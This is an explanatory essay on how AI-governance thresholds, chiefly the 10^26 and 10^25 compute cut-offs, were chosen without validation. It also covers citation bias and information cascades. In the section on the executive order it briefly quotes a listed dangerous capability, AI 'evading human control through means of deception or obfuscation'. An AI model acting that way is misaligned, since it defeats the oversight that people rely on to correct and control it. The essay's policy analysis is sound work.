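# How unvalidated thresholds and rules of thumb become standard in AI evaluation and deployment

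## What a threshold does and what it can rest on

A threshold, or cut-off, is a value of some measure at which a decision changes. For example, an examination board may pass candidates who score 60 marks and fail those who score 59. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), the evaluators who test their systems and the lawmakers who regulate them use thresholds to decide such things as which models need extra safety tests before release, or whether two human graders agree closely enough for a researcher to trust their grades. People often make the same kinds of decisions using a rule of thumb, a simple rule that they follow because it is handy and customary, whether or not anybody has tested it.

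Many current thresholds in AI came into use without a study showing that they were set at the right value. Validating a threshold requires evidence that the measure tracks the outcome people worry about, and that the chosen value serves the decision better than other values would. A threshold can easily have the first kind of evidence without the second.

### From a score to a decision

Most of the important properties of an AI system are matters of degree, such as how well it writes code or how much it would help someone trying to build a weapon. Developers and outside bodies investigate these properties by running evaluations, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks.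 Others are uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and search for weaknesses. Once an evaluation is done, someone still has to decide what to do about the findings.

*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the developers of the free machine-learning library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem of estimating a probability from the problem of deciding how to act on it. For example, two people can accept the same forecast of a 40% chance of rain tomorrow and reasonably differ about whether to take an umbrella, if one of them has a paper manuscript to carry.

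To illustrate the second step, suppose an evaluator tests eight models for hacking ability, scoring each from 0 to 100. The evaluator sends every model at or above the threshold for further testing and releases the rest. Suppose also that we know which four models would do serious harm if released without further testing, though in practice we rarely would.

| Model | Score | Harmful? | Line at 40 | Line at 60 | Line at 80 |
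|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | no | release | release | release |
| B | 35 | no | release | release | release |
| C | 45 | yes | test further | release (missed) | release (missed) |
| D | 55 | no | test further (false alarm) | release | release |
| E | 65 | yes | test further | test further | release (missed) |
| F | 70 | no | test further (false alarm) | test further (false alarm) | release |
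| G | 85 | yes | test further | test further | test further |
| H | 95 | yes | test further | test further | test further |

A false positive is a case that the rule flags but shouldn't, and a false negative is a case that it should flag but misses. With the threshold at 40, the evaluator catches all four harmful models but puts two harmless ones, D and F, through needless tests. With the threshold at 80, there are no needless tests, but two harmful models, C and E, are released to the public. A threshold of 60 produces one error of each kind.

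Every one of these lines makes two errors, so counting errors cannot choose between them. A view about how bad each error is can. If releasing a harmful model costs ten times as much as a needless round of tests, the bill comes to 2 units with the line at 40, 11 at 60 and 20 at 80. Reverse the ratio and the order reverses too. (Decision theory has a formula that turns such a ratio into the best cut-off, provided the scores are accurate probabilities.)

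No threshold sorts all eight models correctly, because the harmful model C scored below the harmless D and F. Only a better test could fix that. Even with a good test, cases close to the threshold remain a problem. Shepard (1980) pointed out in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* that people just above and just below a school pass mark are practically indistinguishable. A test can separate people well above the mark from those well below it, but its classifications near the mark have poor validity.

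### Three choices inside one number

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) distinguishes the thresholds now emerging in AI regulation by metric (what regulators measure) and function (what they use the result for). Anyone who sets a threshold makes both of these decisions and also chooses where to draw the line. A rule such as "models that score 60 or more need further testing" combines all three decisions, and a reader can easily mistake support for one of them for support for the whole rule.

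The hacking test might ask for textbook knowledge, which is easy to grade, when the worry is what a model can do to a real network. The score is then a proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for a hard one, and it may be a poor proxy however carefully the evaluator sets the threshold. Alternatively, the test might be excellent but the threshold of 60 might be a guess. Or the test and threshold might both be sound, but the "further testing" might consist of a form that nobody reads.

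Expert support for a threshold also depends on the consequence of exceeding it. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They gave an average rating of 1.49, among the highest in the survey, to the statement that a company should examine a system further before deploying it if the system exceeds a limit on estimated risk. The average was 0.00 for the statement that exceeding such a limit should trigger a strict rule, for example that the company may not deploy the system at all. The main reason for the lower rating was that current methods of estimating risk are unreliable. These ratings are opinions and do not establish which rule would work better.

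How good a threshold has to be also depends on what happens when it is crossed. A threshold that triggers only a closer look can be fairly rough, since the closer look will clear the false positives. It will still miss the false negatives, because they never get a closer look.

### The kinds of threshold in AI

A compute threshold is a legal or policy trigger set at a total number of computing operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. It is easily confused with FLOPS, which measures speed in operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition between states, compares the two to a stock and a flow. It defines a petaFLOP as a quadrillion operations, so a machine running at one petaFLOPS performs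 86,400 petaFLOP in a day. At that speed, it would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, the figure in a 2023 executive order that the US government has since rescinded.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards or a pause. People often call the threshold a red line if no safeguard would make the ability acceptable. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a maximum yearly chance of an accident that kills more than a given number of people.

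*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares thresholds based on compute, estimated risk and capability. Compute is simple to measure, and models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Estimated risk is closest to what society cares about, but it is the hardest to estimate. Capability lies between the two, and companies use it most in their safety frameworks, although a test of ability alone can fail to account for how people will use a system after release.

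Two other kinds of threshold receive less public debate. A statistical threshold is a value at which researchers treat a result as good enough, such as a score of 0.8 for agreement between raters. An operating setting is a number inside a running system, such as the probability at which a filter blocks a message.

### Four things a number can rest on

The best support for a threshold is a measured link to outcomes. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. School testing has a more modest version, the contrasting-groups method, in which judges sort pupils into those who have mastered a subject and those who have not, then compare the two groups' scores. Such evidence is limited for advanced AI because there is little historical data and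 systems may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

A measured link rarely settles the exact threshold, though. If harm rises smoothly with the score, no point on the curve stands out, and the choice depends on the second kind of support, a stated weighing of consequences. Shepard separates classroom tests, which tell a teacher whether a pupil is ready for the next topic, from licensing examinations, which protect the public from incompetent professionals. A teacher can correct a wrong decision within days, but a patient may not be able to correct a licensing board's, so tests of the same quality could deserve different pass marks in the two settings. Any threshold implies such a weighing, even if unstated, and writing it down lets other people dispute it.

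The third basis is convention, a value that people share because sharing it is useful. Counting FLOP is an example. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026), a technical paper on AI model design, counts an addition, a division, a logarithm and a square root as one operation each. Its stated aim is consistency between methods, and it does not claim to match exactly what the hardware does. Another counting rule could work as well if everyone adopted it. A shared rule makes FLOP counts comparable, but it provides no evidence about whether models above a given FLOP threshold are dangerous.

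The last is habit, where people keep a number because it was already there. By default, scikit-learn assigns a case to a class when the estimated probability of that class exceeds 0.5, though according to the library's documentation this "may not be optimal for the task at hand". There is nothing wrong with supplying a default, since software needs a starting value. Habit begins when a user keeps the 0.5 without asking whether a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful in their case. Habit and convention look alike from outside because everybody uses the same number in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would be lost if a single user changed the number. If that user's results would no longer be comparable with everyone else's, the number is serving as a convention.

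Expert judgment does not need a category of its own, because experts may be estimating a link to outcomes, weighing costs or repeating a customary figure. Readers can't tell which from the number alone. Educational testing has a procedure, the Angoff method, that makes the judgment explicit. Each judge imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass, estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly, and adds up the chances. Ten questions at 80% each give a pass mark of 8. The result depends on the candidate the judges imagine. It also depends on the procedure. Shepard reports that a rival technique, in which judges strike out the wrong answers that a barely competent candidate would recognise, consistently produced lower pass marks than other ways of judging the questions.

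The AI field has not yet agreed on what kind of justification a threshold needs. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that thresholds should be justified (average 1.42), but not on how. For risk thresholds, their support was lukewarm and nearly equal for expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They also wanted thresholds to be the same across countries (1.14), which is a reason to have a common number but doesn't settle what it should be. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

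### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

People often call a threshold arbitrary, and they can mean two things by it. One is that the line could have been a little higher or lower. Courts have long accepted this as unavoidable. In *State v. Evans* (1907), the Wisconsin Supreme Court observed that a person aged twenty years and eleven months may be as competent as one of twenty-one, and that a town of 999 people does not differ appreciably from a town of 1,000. Neither fact voids a law that draws its line there. The US Supreme Court took the same view in *Dominion Hotel, Inc. v. Arizona* (1919), reasoning that where differences are of degree, some cases will fall very near the line, and that the law constantly has to draw such lines.

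The other complaint about a threshold is that nobody checked it. The article *Line Drawing in the Dark* says that legal actors often set cut-offs with little or none of the information they would need to serve the law's goals. It gives the example of jurors who must decide whether a defendant's recklessness was extreme enough to make a killing murder. They don't know where earlier juries drew that line or how their own choice of where to draw it will affect the sentence.

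This ambiguity was central to a dispute among specialists in educational testing. In 1978 Gene Glass argued that every method of setting pass marks was arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods 1* (2025), a training text from the National Council on Measurement in Education, quotes his description of the process as "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". James Popham replied that a standard can depend on judgment without being capricious, and most of the field agreed with him. Shepard accepted the distinction but did not think it answered Glass's objection, because even a carefully chosen cut-off misclassifies people.

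Both meanings apply to the hacking test. Moving the line from 60 to 61 changes nothing, since no model scored 60, so an evaluator can reasonably pick the rounder number. Moving it from 60 to 40 would catch the harmful model C but also send the harmless model D for needless tests. An evaluator who chose 60 without looking at either model could be criticised in the second sense, and it would be no defence that the line had to go somewhere.

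## How 10^26 and 10^25 were chosen as compute thresholds

The two best-known compute thresholds are 10^26 operations, from a US executive order, and 10^25, from the European Union's AI Act. Both date from late 2023. Public documents show much about what the people who proposed such figures knew and wanted, but not who made the final choice.

### An example in an appendix

In July 2023, 24 researchers from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed regulating "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Some duties would begin before a developer trains such a model. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a regulator would have to rely on some feature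 of the plan, such as the data, the algorithms or the amount of computation.

In an appendix on legal definitions, they wrote that no rigorous method existed for telling in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities, so they had no definite recommendation. They instead offered several options, including covering any foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than some amount of computation, "for example, 10^26 FLOP".

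Scaling laws supported using compute as the measure. These are regular patterns in how models improve as developers train them with more computation and data. Models trained with more compute tended to have broader and deeper abilities, so it was reasonable to expect dangerous abilities to increase with compute too. But the scaling laws don't favour 10^26 over 10^25 or 10^27, and the appendix contains no calculation that leads to 10^26.

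A few paragraphs later, the paper used the same number to suggest an exemption for small companies and academics, covering models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP", or 10^26. This exemption had better support than the presumption that larger models might be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any broadly capable model of the time had the abilities they feared, so experience with existing models gave some reason to exempt models of that size. Nobody had experience with models above 10^26, or with models between the largest existing one and 10^26.

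A footnote in the paper estimated that 10^26 operations would cost nearly or more than $100 million in compute alone. The paper treated the high cost as an advantage, since a developer who can afford such a training run can probably afford to comply with regulations. It also predicted that as algorithms improved, the same amount of computation would produce a more capable model, so models just under a fixed threshold would become more likely to be dangerous. It suggested a formula that would lower the threshold as new models did better on standard benchmarks, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. For example, if developers needed half as much computation each year to reach the same ability, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 5 × 10^25 after one year and 1.25 × 10^25 after three.

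Another option in the appendix was more closely tied to evidence. A regulator could cover only models likely to be more capable than the best model already shown to be safe, so that the threshold would move with each round of tests. The authors doubted this would be easy to apply, because a new model trained with less computation might still have better data or a better algorithm, and developers may be unwilling to reveal such details.

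### The executive order of October 2023

Three months later, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) made 10^26 operations a legal reporting threshold. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which it defined largely by their ability to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The Secretary was to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the first conditions were set, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences.

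Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, or in about a month at 40% of it.

Companies over the training threshold had to report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results to the government. These provisions did not ban the training or release of any model. They also contain no explanation for any of the three figures.

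Neither the order nor the related Senate documents contain direct evidence that the order's drafters took 10^26 from the appendix, but the order's wording suggests that they knew the paper. Anderljung and colleagues listed among their dangerous abilities "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order's definition includes "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the two groups may have shared advisers or an earlier draft. The order's 10^23 threshold for biological models probably came from somewhere else, since the paper excluded narrow biological models from its definition of frontier AI on the ground that more targeted rules would suit them better.

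Another possible origin is the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government. In April 2023, before the paper appeared, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, spoke at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report computing clusters, training runs and models "above a certain size". The order used that law for the same purpose. In September 2023 his colleague Jeff Alstott told a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee that security requirements could start with models "several times larger than any AI system made today". Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, above 10^25 operations. Someone who started from Alstott's description and rounded to a power of ten could have reached 10^26 without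 reading the appendix.

In a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican and an opponent of the order, cited a Politico report on RAND's role. According to Politico, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in the section that contains the thresholds. A RAND spokesperson had said the organisation made initial recommendations for some provisions. Neither account identifies who proposed 10^26 or gives their reasons.

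### From operations to dollars

In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* how much it would cost a developer to reach each threshold. He assumed that the developer rents H100s, then Nvidia's latest chips, at $2 an hour each. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at low numerical precision, and Clark assumed that a well-run project achieves 40% of that rate.

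| Step | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per chip per second (2 × 10^15 × 0.4) | 8 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^14 |
| Useful operations per chip-hour (× 3,600) | 2.88 × 10^18 | 2.88 × 10^18 |
| Chip-hours needed | 34.7 million | 3.47 million |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $69.4 million | $6.94 million |
| Cost with half as much again for bugs and failures | $104 million | $10.4 million |

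A compute threshold specifies an exact number of operations, but estimates of what they cost vary severalfold with the assumptions. Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $119 million on Nvidia's A100 chips and $69 million on the newer H100s, before any allowance for failures. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) estimates about $70 million for 10^26 operations and $7 million for 10^25, counting only chip rental for the final training run. The European Commission has put the cost of reaching its 10^25 threshold at tens of millions of euros.

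Clark reasoned that very few companies were likely to have spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, including, he guessed, the French company Mistral. He therefore predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had anticipated.

### The EU's lower threshold

EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, about six weeks after the executive order. Under the act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The company must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

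The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A published after the law was in place, says the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, those that match or exceed the capabilities of the best so far. The Commission does not explain how the negotiators settled on 10^25, but the number fits that aim. Heim and Koessler reported that by July 2024 one model available in the EU had officially crossed the threshold, and outside estimates put a few others over it, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

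The Commission's explanation therefore covers which models the threshold captures, but not how dangerous they are. The threshold would have captured the leading models of 2023 even if they had all proved harmless. It would also have captured them if serious danger began at 10^24, but it would then have missed many other dangerous models. The Commission argues that the leading models should be watched because they may bring new risks as they advance the state of the art. It accepts that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example because they reach many people, and it can designate such models individually.

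The act itself contains a more demanding standard. *Recital 111*, part of its explanatory preamble, says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. It describes compute more modestly, as one of the relevant approximations for capability. Lawmakers adopted an "initial threshold" and left others to find out whether it met the standard. The recital calls on the Commission to adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks, and on the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, to consult scientists, industry and civil society.

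### Why these values and not others

Compute is appealing as a threshold largely because a developer can estimate it before training, from the design of the model. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A plan for 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to 3 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU's threshold and under the American one. EU law relies on such estimates, since a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25. A company could not know this in advance if the threshold were a score on a test of the finished model.

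Both governments chose a power of ten. A figure such as 3 × 10^25 would have implied a precision that nobody had, and there was no standard method for counting training operations. But powers of ten are far apart. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so choosing 10^26 over 10^25 could delay the first reports by well over a year.

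The largest models of the day narrowed the choice further. Heim and Koessler describe three places to put a threshold relative to this frontier, with ranges as of mid-2024. A threshold above the frontier, at 10^26 to 10^27, covers only the next generation of models, whose abilities are hardest to foresee, but may miss risky models that already exist. A threshold at the frontier, at 10^25 to 10^26, lets a government check companies' claims that their current models are safe. A threshold below the frontier, at 10^24 to 10^25, gives a margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless. The US put its threshold above the frontier, and the EU put its threshold at the frontier. Both used the same measure and considered much the same models, but their thresholds differed by a factor of ten because the US wanted advance notice of new models and the EU wanted to put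 duties on the current leaders.

Heim and Koessler also argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. The EU has the heavier duties but the lower threshold, the opposite of what this principle alone would suggest. However, a company whose model crosses the threshold can avoid the extra duties by showing that the model poses no systemic risk.

Developers' ability to pay was a reason to set the threshold high. A threshold reached only by training runs that cost about $100 million exempts nearly all universities and start-ups, which makes it cheaper to enforce and easier to defend politically. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, 10^26 operations would cost a tenth as much after seven years,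 about what 10^25 operations cost at the start. The price of a training run is also very weak evidence of where danger begins, though it helps identify who can bear the cost of regulation.

### Hooker's objection and the reply

The most detailed early criticism came from Sara Hooker, who then led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker wrote that no policy using 10^26 or 10^25 had justified that number over a larger or smaller one. She was one of the 24 people listed as authors of the 2023 proposal, which carried a note that being listed did not imply agreement with all of it.

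She accepted that some risks grow with scale. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more of their training data, which can expose private information. But these effects appear in models trained with far less compute than either threshold, so they don't justify starting at 10^25 or 10^26. She took this as a sign that governments were acting on a belief about unknown risks in future models, and asked them to specify those risks.

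Her other evidence concerns the link between compute and ability. Aya 23 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She attributed much of the recent progress to better data and training methods, and noted that developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute more when it answers. The comparison of model sizes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of parameters doesn't determine how much compute training used. A small model trained on a lot of text can use more than a large one trained on little. Still, the evidence on data and methods supports her broader point that the same amount of compute can produce very different models.

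Hooker proposed setting the threshold each year at a percentile of that year's models, ranked by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. This would keep the threshold from going out of date. Somebody would still have to choose the percentile, and a threshold at the 95th would flag one model in twenty whether or not that year's models were dangerous.

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because it is linked to risk only through a chain of imperfect correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean more risk. If each correlation were 0.8, for example, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

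Their answer is to ask less of the measure. They would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look, and let tests of ability determine which safeguards a company needs. For that purpose compute has practical advantages over other measures. It is cheap to calculate, outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secrets, and a developer who cuts it to avoid regulation will usually end up with a less capable model. In an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in September 2024, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, called the FLOP count "sort of the best thing we have". Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told the same reporters that the metric had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete, since developers were doing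 more with smaller models. (The story gave the American threshold as 10^26 operations per second. That would be a million times the speed at which the order required companies to report a computing cluster.)

This answers well why governments used compute at all, but it doesn't address Hooker's objection to the particular numbers. Even a first filter has to be low enough to catch the dangerous models, and nobody had shown that 10^26 was low enough.

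The defence also changed in revision. In April 2024 Heim wrote that the executive order used 10^26 because it assessed that no current model had abilities of significant concern. In the expanded version that August, he and Koessler wrote that if a regulator sets a threshold at 10^26, this "should be because" it believes that no current model has such abilities. The later wording is more accurate because it gives a reason for choosing 10^26 without claiming that the number was chosen for that reason. The order's threshold provisions contain no assessment of current models.

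## How repeated expert opinion comes to pass for evidence

The figure of 10^26 operations appeared as an example in a paper's appendix and, three months later, as a threshold in an executive order. Someone who sees a number in several respectable places may assume that somebody has checked it. That assumption is reasonable if the people who repeat the number have each looked into it, but if they have relied on one another, the repetition may add no evidence.

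### Citation without new data

A detailed example comes from research on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also forms in these patients' muscle fibres and injures them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) searched the English-language papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, and found 242 that discussed this belief, connected by 675 citations. He recorded which papers contained experimental data on the claim and whether each citation supported or criticised it.

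Four influential papers reported experiments that supported the claim, and six reported experiments that weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. Three independent laboratories, whose papers were among the six, examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 later citations to these experiments, or about 50 each, compared with about two for each critical paper.

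Greenberg calls this citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Authors left out the critical results, though nobody had published a rebuttal of them. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the neglect, because the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers had also produced two of the neglected ones.

A second distortion is amplification, in which support for a claim grows through papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. If a review article cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review, they create 40 new paths to the experiments without any new experiment being done. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view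 had 28 paths. A single review article was on 63% of all the paths, and four reviews by the same research group were on 95%.

The remaining distortion is invention, in which authors use citations to present a claim as fact when no study has established it. One early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it as the source for stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Altogether, authors supported versions of this statement with 37 citations, nine of which were to papers that did not discuss the order of events.

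Invention can also reverse a result. One group of researchers found no beta amyloid in three of five patients, and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this study as confirming the claim. Within ten years, those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

Numerical thresholds are easy to distort in this way. An author may write "for example, 10^26" to show that the number is only an illustration, but the next author can copy the number and leave out "for example".

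To find out how much the neglect of contrary results mattered, Greenberg simulated the network as if everyone who made the supportive claim had also cited the equivalent critical evidence. He then ranked the papers with a method like those search engines use for web pages. Five of the six neglected papers now ranked as authorities alongside the supportive ones. Leaving out the critical evidence had therefore been enough to make a disputed claim look settled. He did not test whether the claim was true, so his result concerns only the specialists' confidence in it. That confidence also affected funding. He obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found citation bias or invention in eight.

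Researchers have also found this pattern elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. These studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature* found a much milder bias in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Papers reporting harm to health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers reporting none. Papers by more authoritative authors were also more likely to be cited.

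### Imitation among reasonable people

People can agree more strongly than their evidence warrants, even when nobody is careless. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how with a simple economic model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In the model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a medical treatment or a safety threshold. At the start, adopting it is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person has a private piece of evidence that is more likely than not to point to the right answer. Everyone can see what earlier people decided, but not the evidence they had.

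Suppose each piece of evidence is right 70% of the time. The process then runs as follows:

1. The first person has nothing else to go on and follows her own evidence.
2. The second person can work out the first person's evidence from her decision. If his own evidence agrees, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two people made different choices, their decisions cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. If both adopted, the third person adopts too, even if her own evidence is against it.
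4. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her decision. He faces the same choice as she did and also adopts, as does everyone after him.

The third step is surprising, but the arithmetic supports it. If adopting is right, the first person adopts with probability 0.7. The second then adopts with probability 0.85, which is 0.7 for favourable evidence plus half of the remaining 0.3 for the coin toss. The chance of two adoptions is therefore 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.595. If adopting is wrong, the same calculation gives 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.195. The third person's unfavourable evidence has a probability of 0.3 if adopting is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. Multiplying by these gives 0.179 and 0.137, so she should still put the probability that adopting is right at about 57%.

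From that point on, the group is in an information cascade, in which each person follows the earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence. Two rejections at the start likewise produce a cascade of rejection. The table shows how likely each outcome is when the evidence is right 70% of the time.

| People who have decided | Cascade on the right answer | Cascade on the wrong answer | No cascade yet |
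|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| Eventually | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

About one cascade in four settles on the wrong answer, however many people join, so the group does hardly better than one person acting alone. If 11 people voted on their own evidence without seeing each other's votes, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. When 11 people decide in turn, they have the same evidence between them, but most of it never affects a decision.

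Respected experts can make this worse. If the person with the best evidence decides first, everyone else follows her, and the group uses only her evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that when everyone after the first person has equally good evidence, people from the third onwards do better if the first person's evidence is slightly worse than the others' than if it is slightly better. This is because the second person then still consults his own evidence, and later people can learn from it. For the same reason, people may be less likely to check a figure proposed by a well-regarded group.

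Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest the removal of children's tonsils as a possible real case. For decades surgeons operated on millions of children more or less routinely, without controlled studies to support the practice. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others had three times as much as the national rate. Differences in medical opinion were the only explanation anyone could find. This variation is what one would expect if doctors in each region had followed local pioneers, though it doesn't prove that they did.

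The model applies best where people can see a decision but not the reasons for it. A scientific paper normally gives its reasons, so a careful reader can judge them. A legal threshold published without an explanation fits the model better, since an official in another country sees only that a government chose it.

That official might also copy the number because companies benefit from having one rule in several countries. The number is then a convention, and it becomes harder to change as more countries adopt it. A cascade doesn't get stronger as more people join, because it still rests on the evidence of the first few. A small amount of new public evidence can therefore be enough to make the next person reconsider. In one version of the model, where private evidence is right 75% of the time, the group ends up in the right cascade 81% of the time without any public evidence, and 98% of the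 time with an average of ten pieces of public evidence per thousand people.

An error can persist long after contrary evidence is published. Greenberg thought the belief about beta amyloid was possibly an information cascade, and it survived for 12 years after all the contrary results had appeared in print. No review article mentioned those results, so many authors may not have known about them. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* lists other fundamentally flawed claims that have spread through academic work for decades, including the idea that patients who take opioids for chronic pain rarely become addicted. Publishing a test of a threshold may therefore achieve little unless the people who use the threshold hear about it.

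### Counting experts whose errors overlap

Experts who have never read one another's work may still make the same mistakes, because they trained in similar ways and rely on the same data. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

The simplest case has *n* equally accurate experts who estimate the same quantity. Let *v* be the variance of each expert's error (the average of its square, if the experts are not biased in one direction), and let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors. When *r* is 0, one expert's error tells us nothing about another's, and when it is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of the error in their average estimate is:

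(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For *m* independent experts it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, *m* is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. Adding more experts hardly helps, because *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as |
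|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Researchers have often found high correlations between experts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. However, these are correlations between the experts' judgements, and the formula needs correlations between their errors. Good forecasters tend to agree simply because they are all close to the truth.

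Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, avoided this problem by comparing experts' forecasts with what turned out to be true. He used data from 698 experts on 40 panels. For each forecast, he calculated where the true value fell within the range the expert had considered possible. The average correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39. This correlation isn't exactly the *r* in the formula, but if we use it as a rough guide, a panel of 17 experts, about the average size, is worth 2.3 independent ones.

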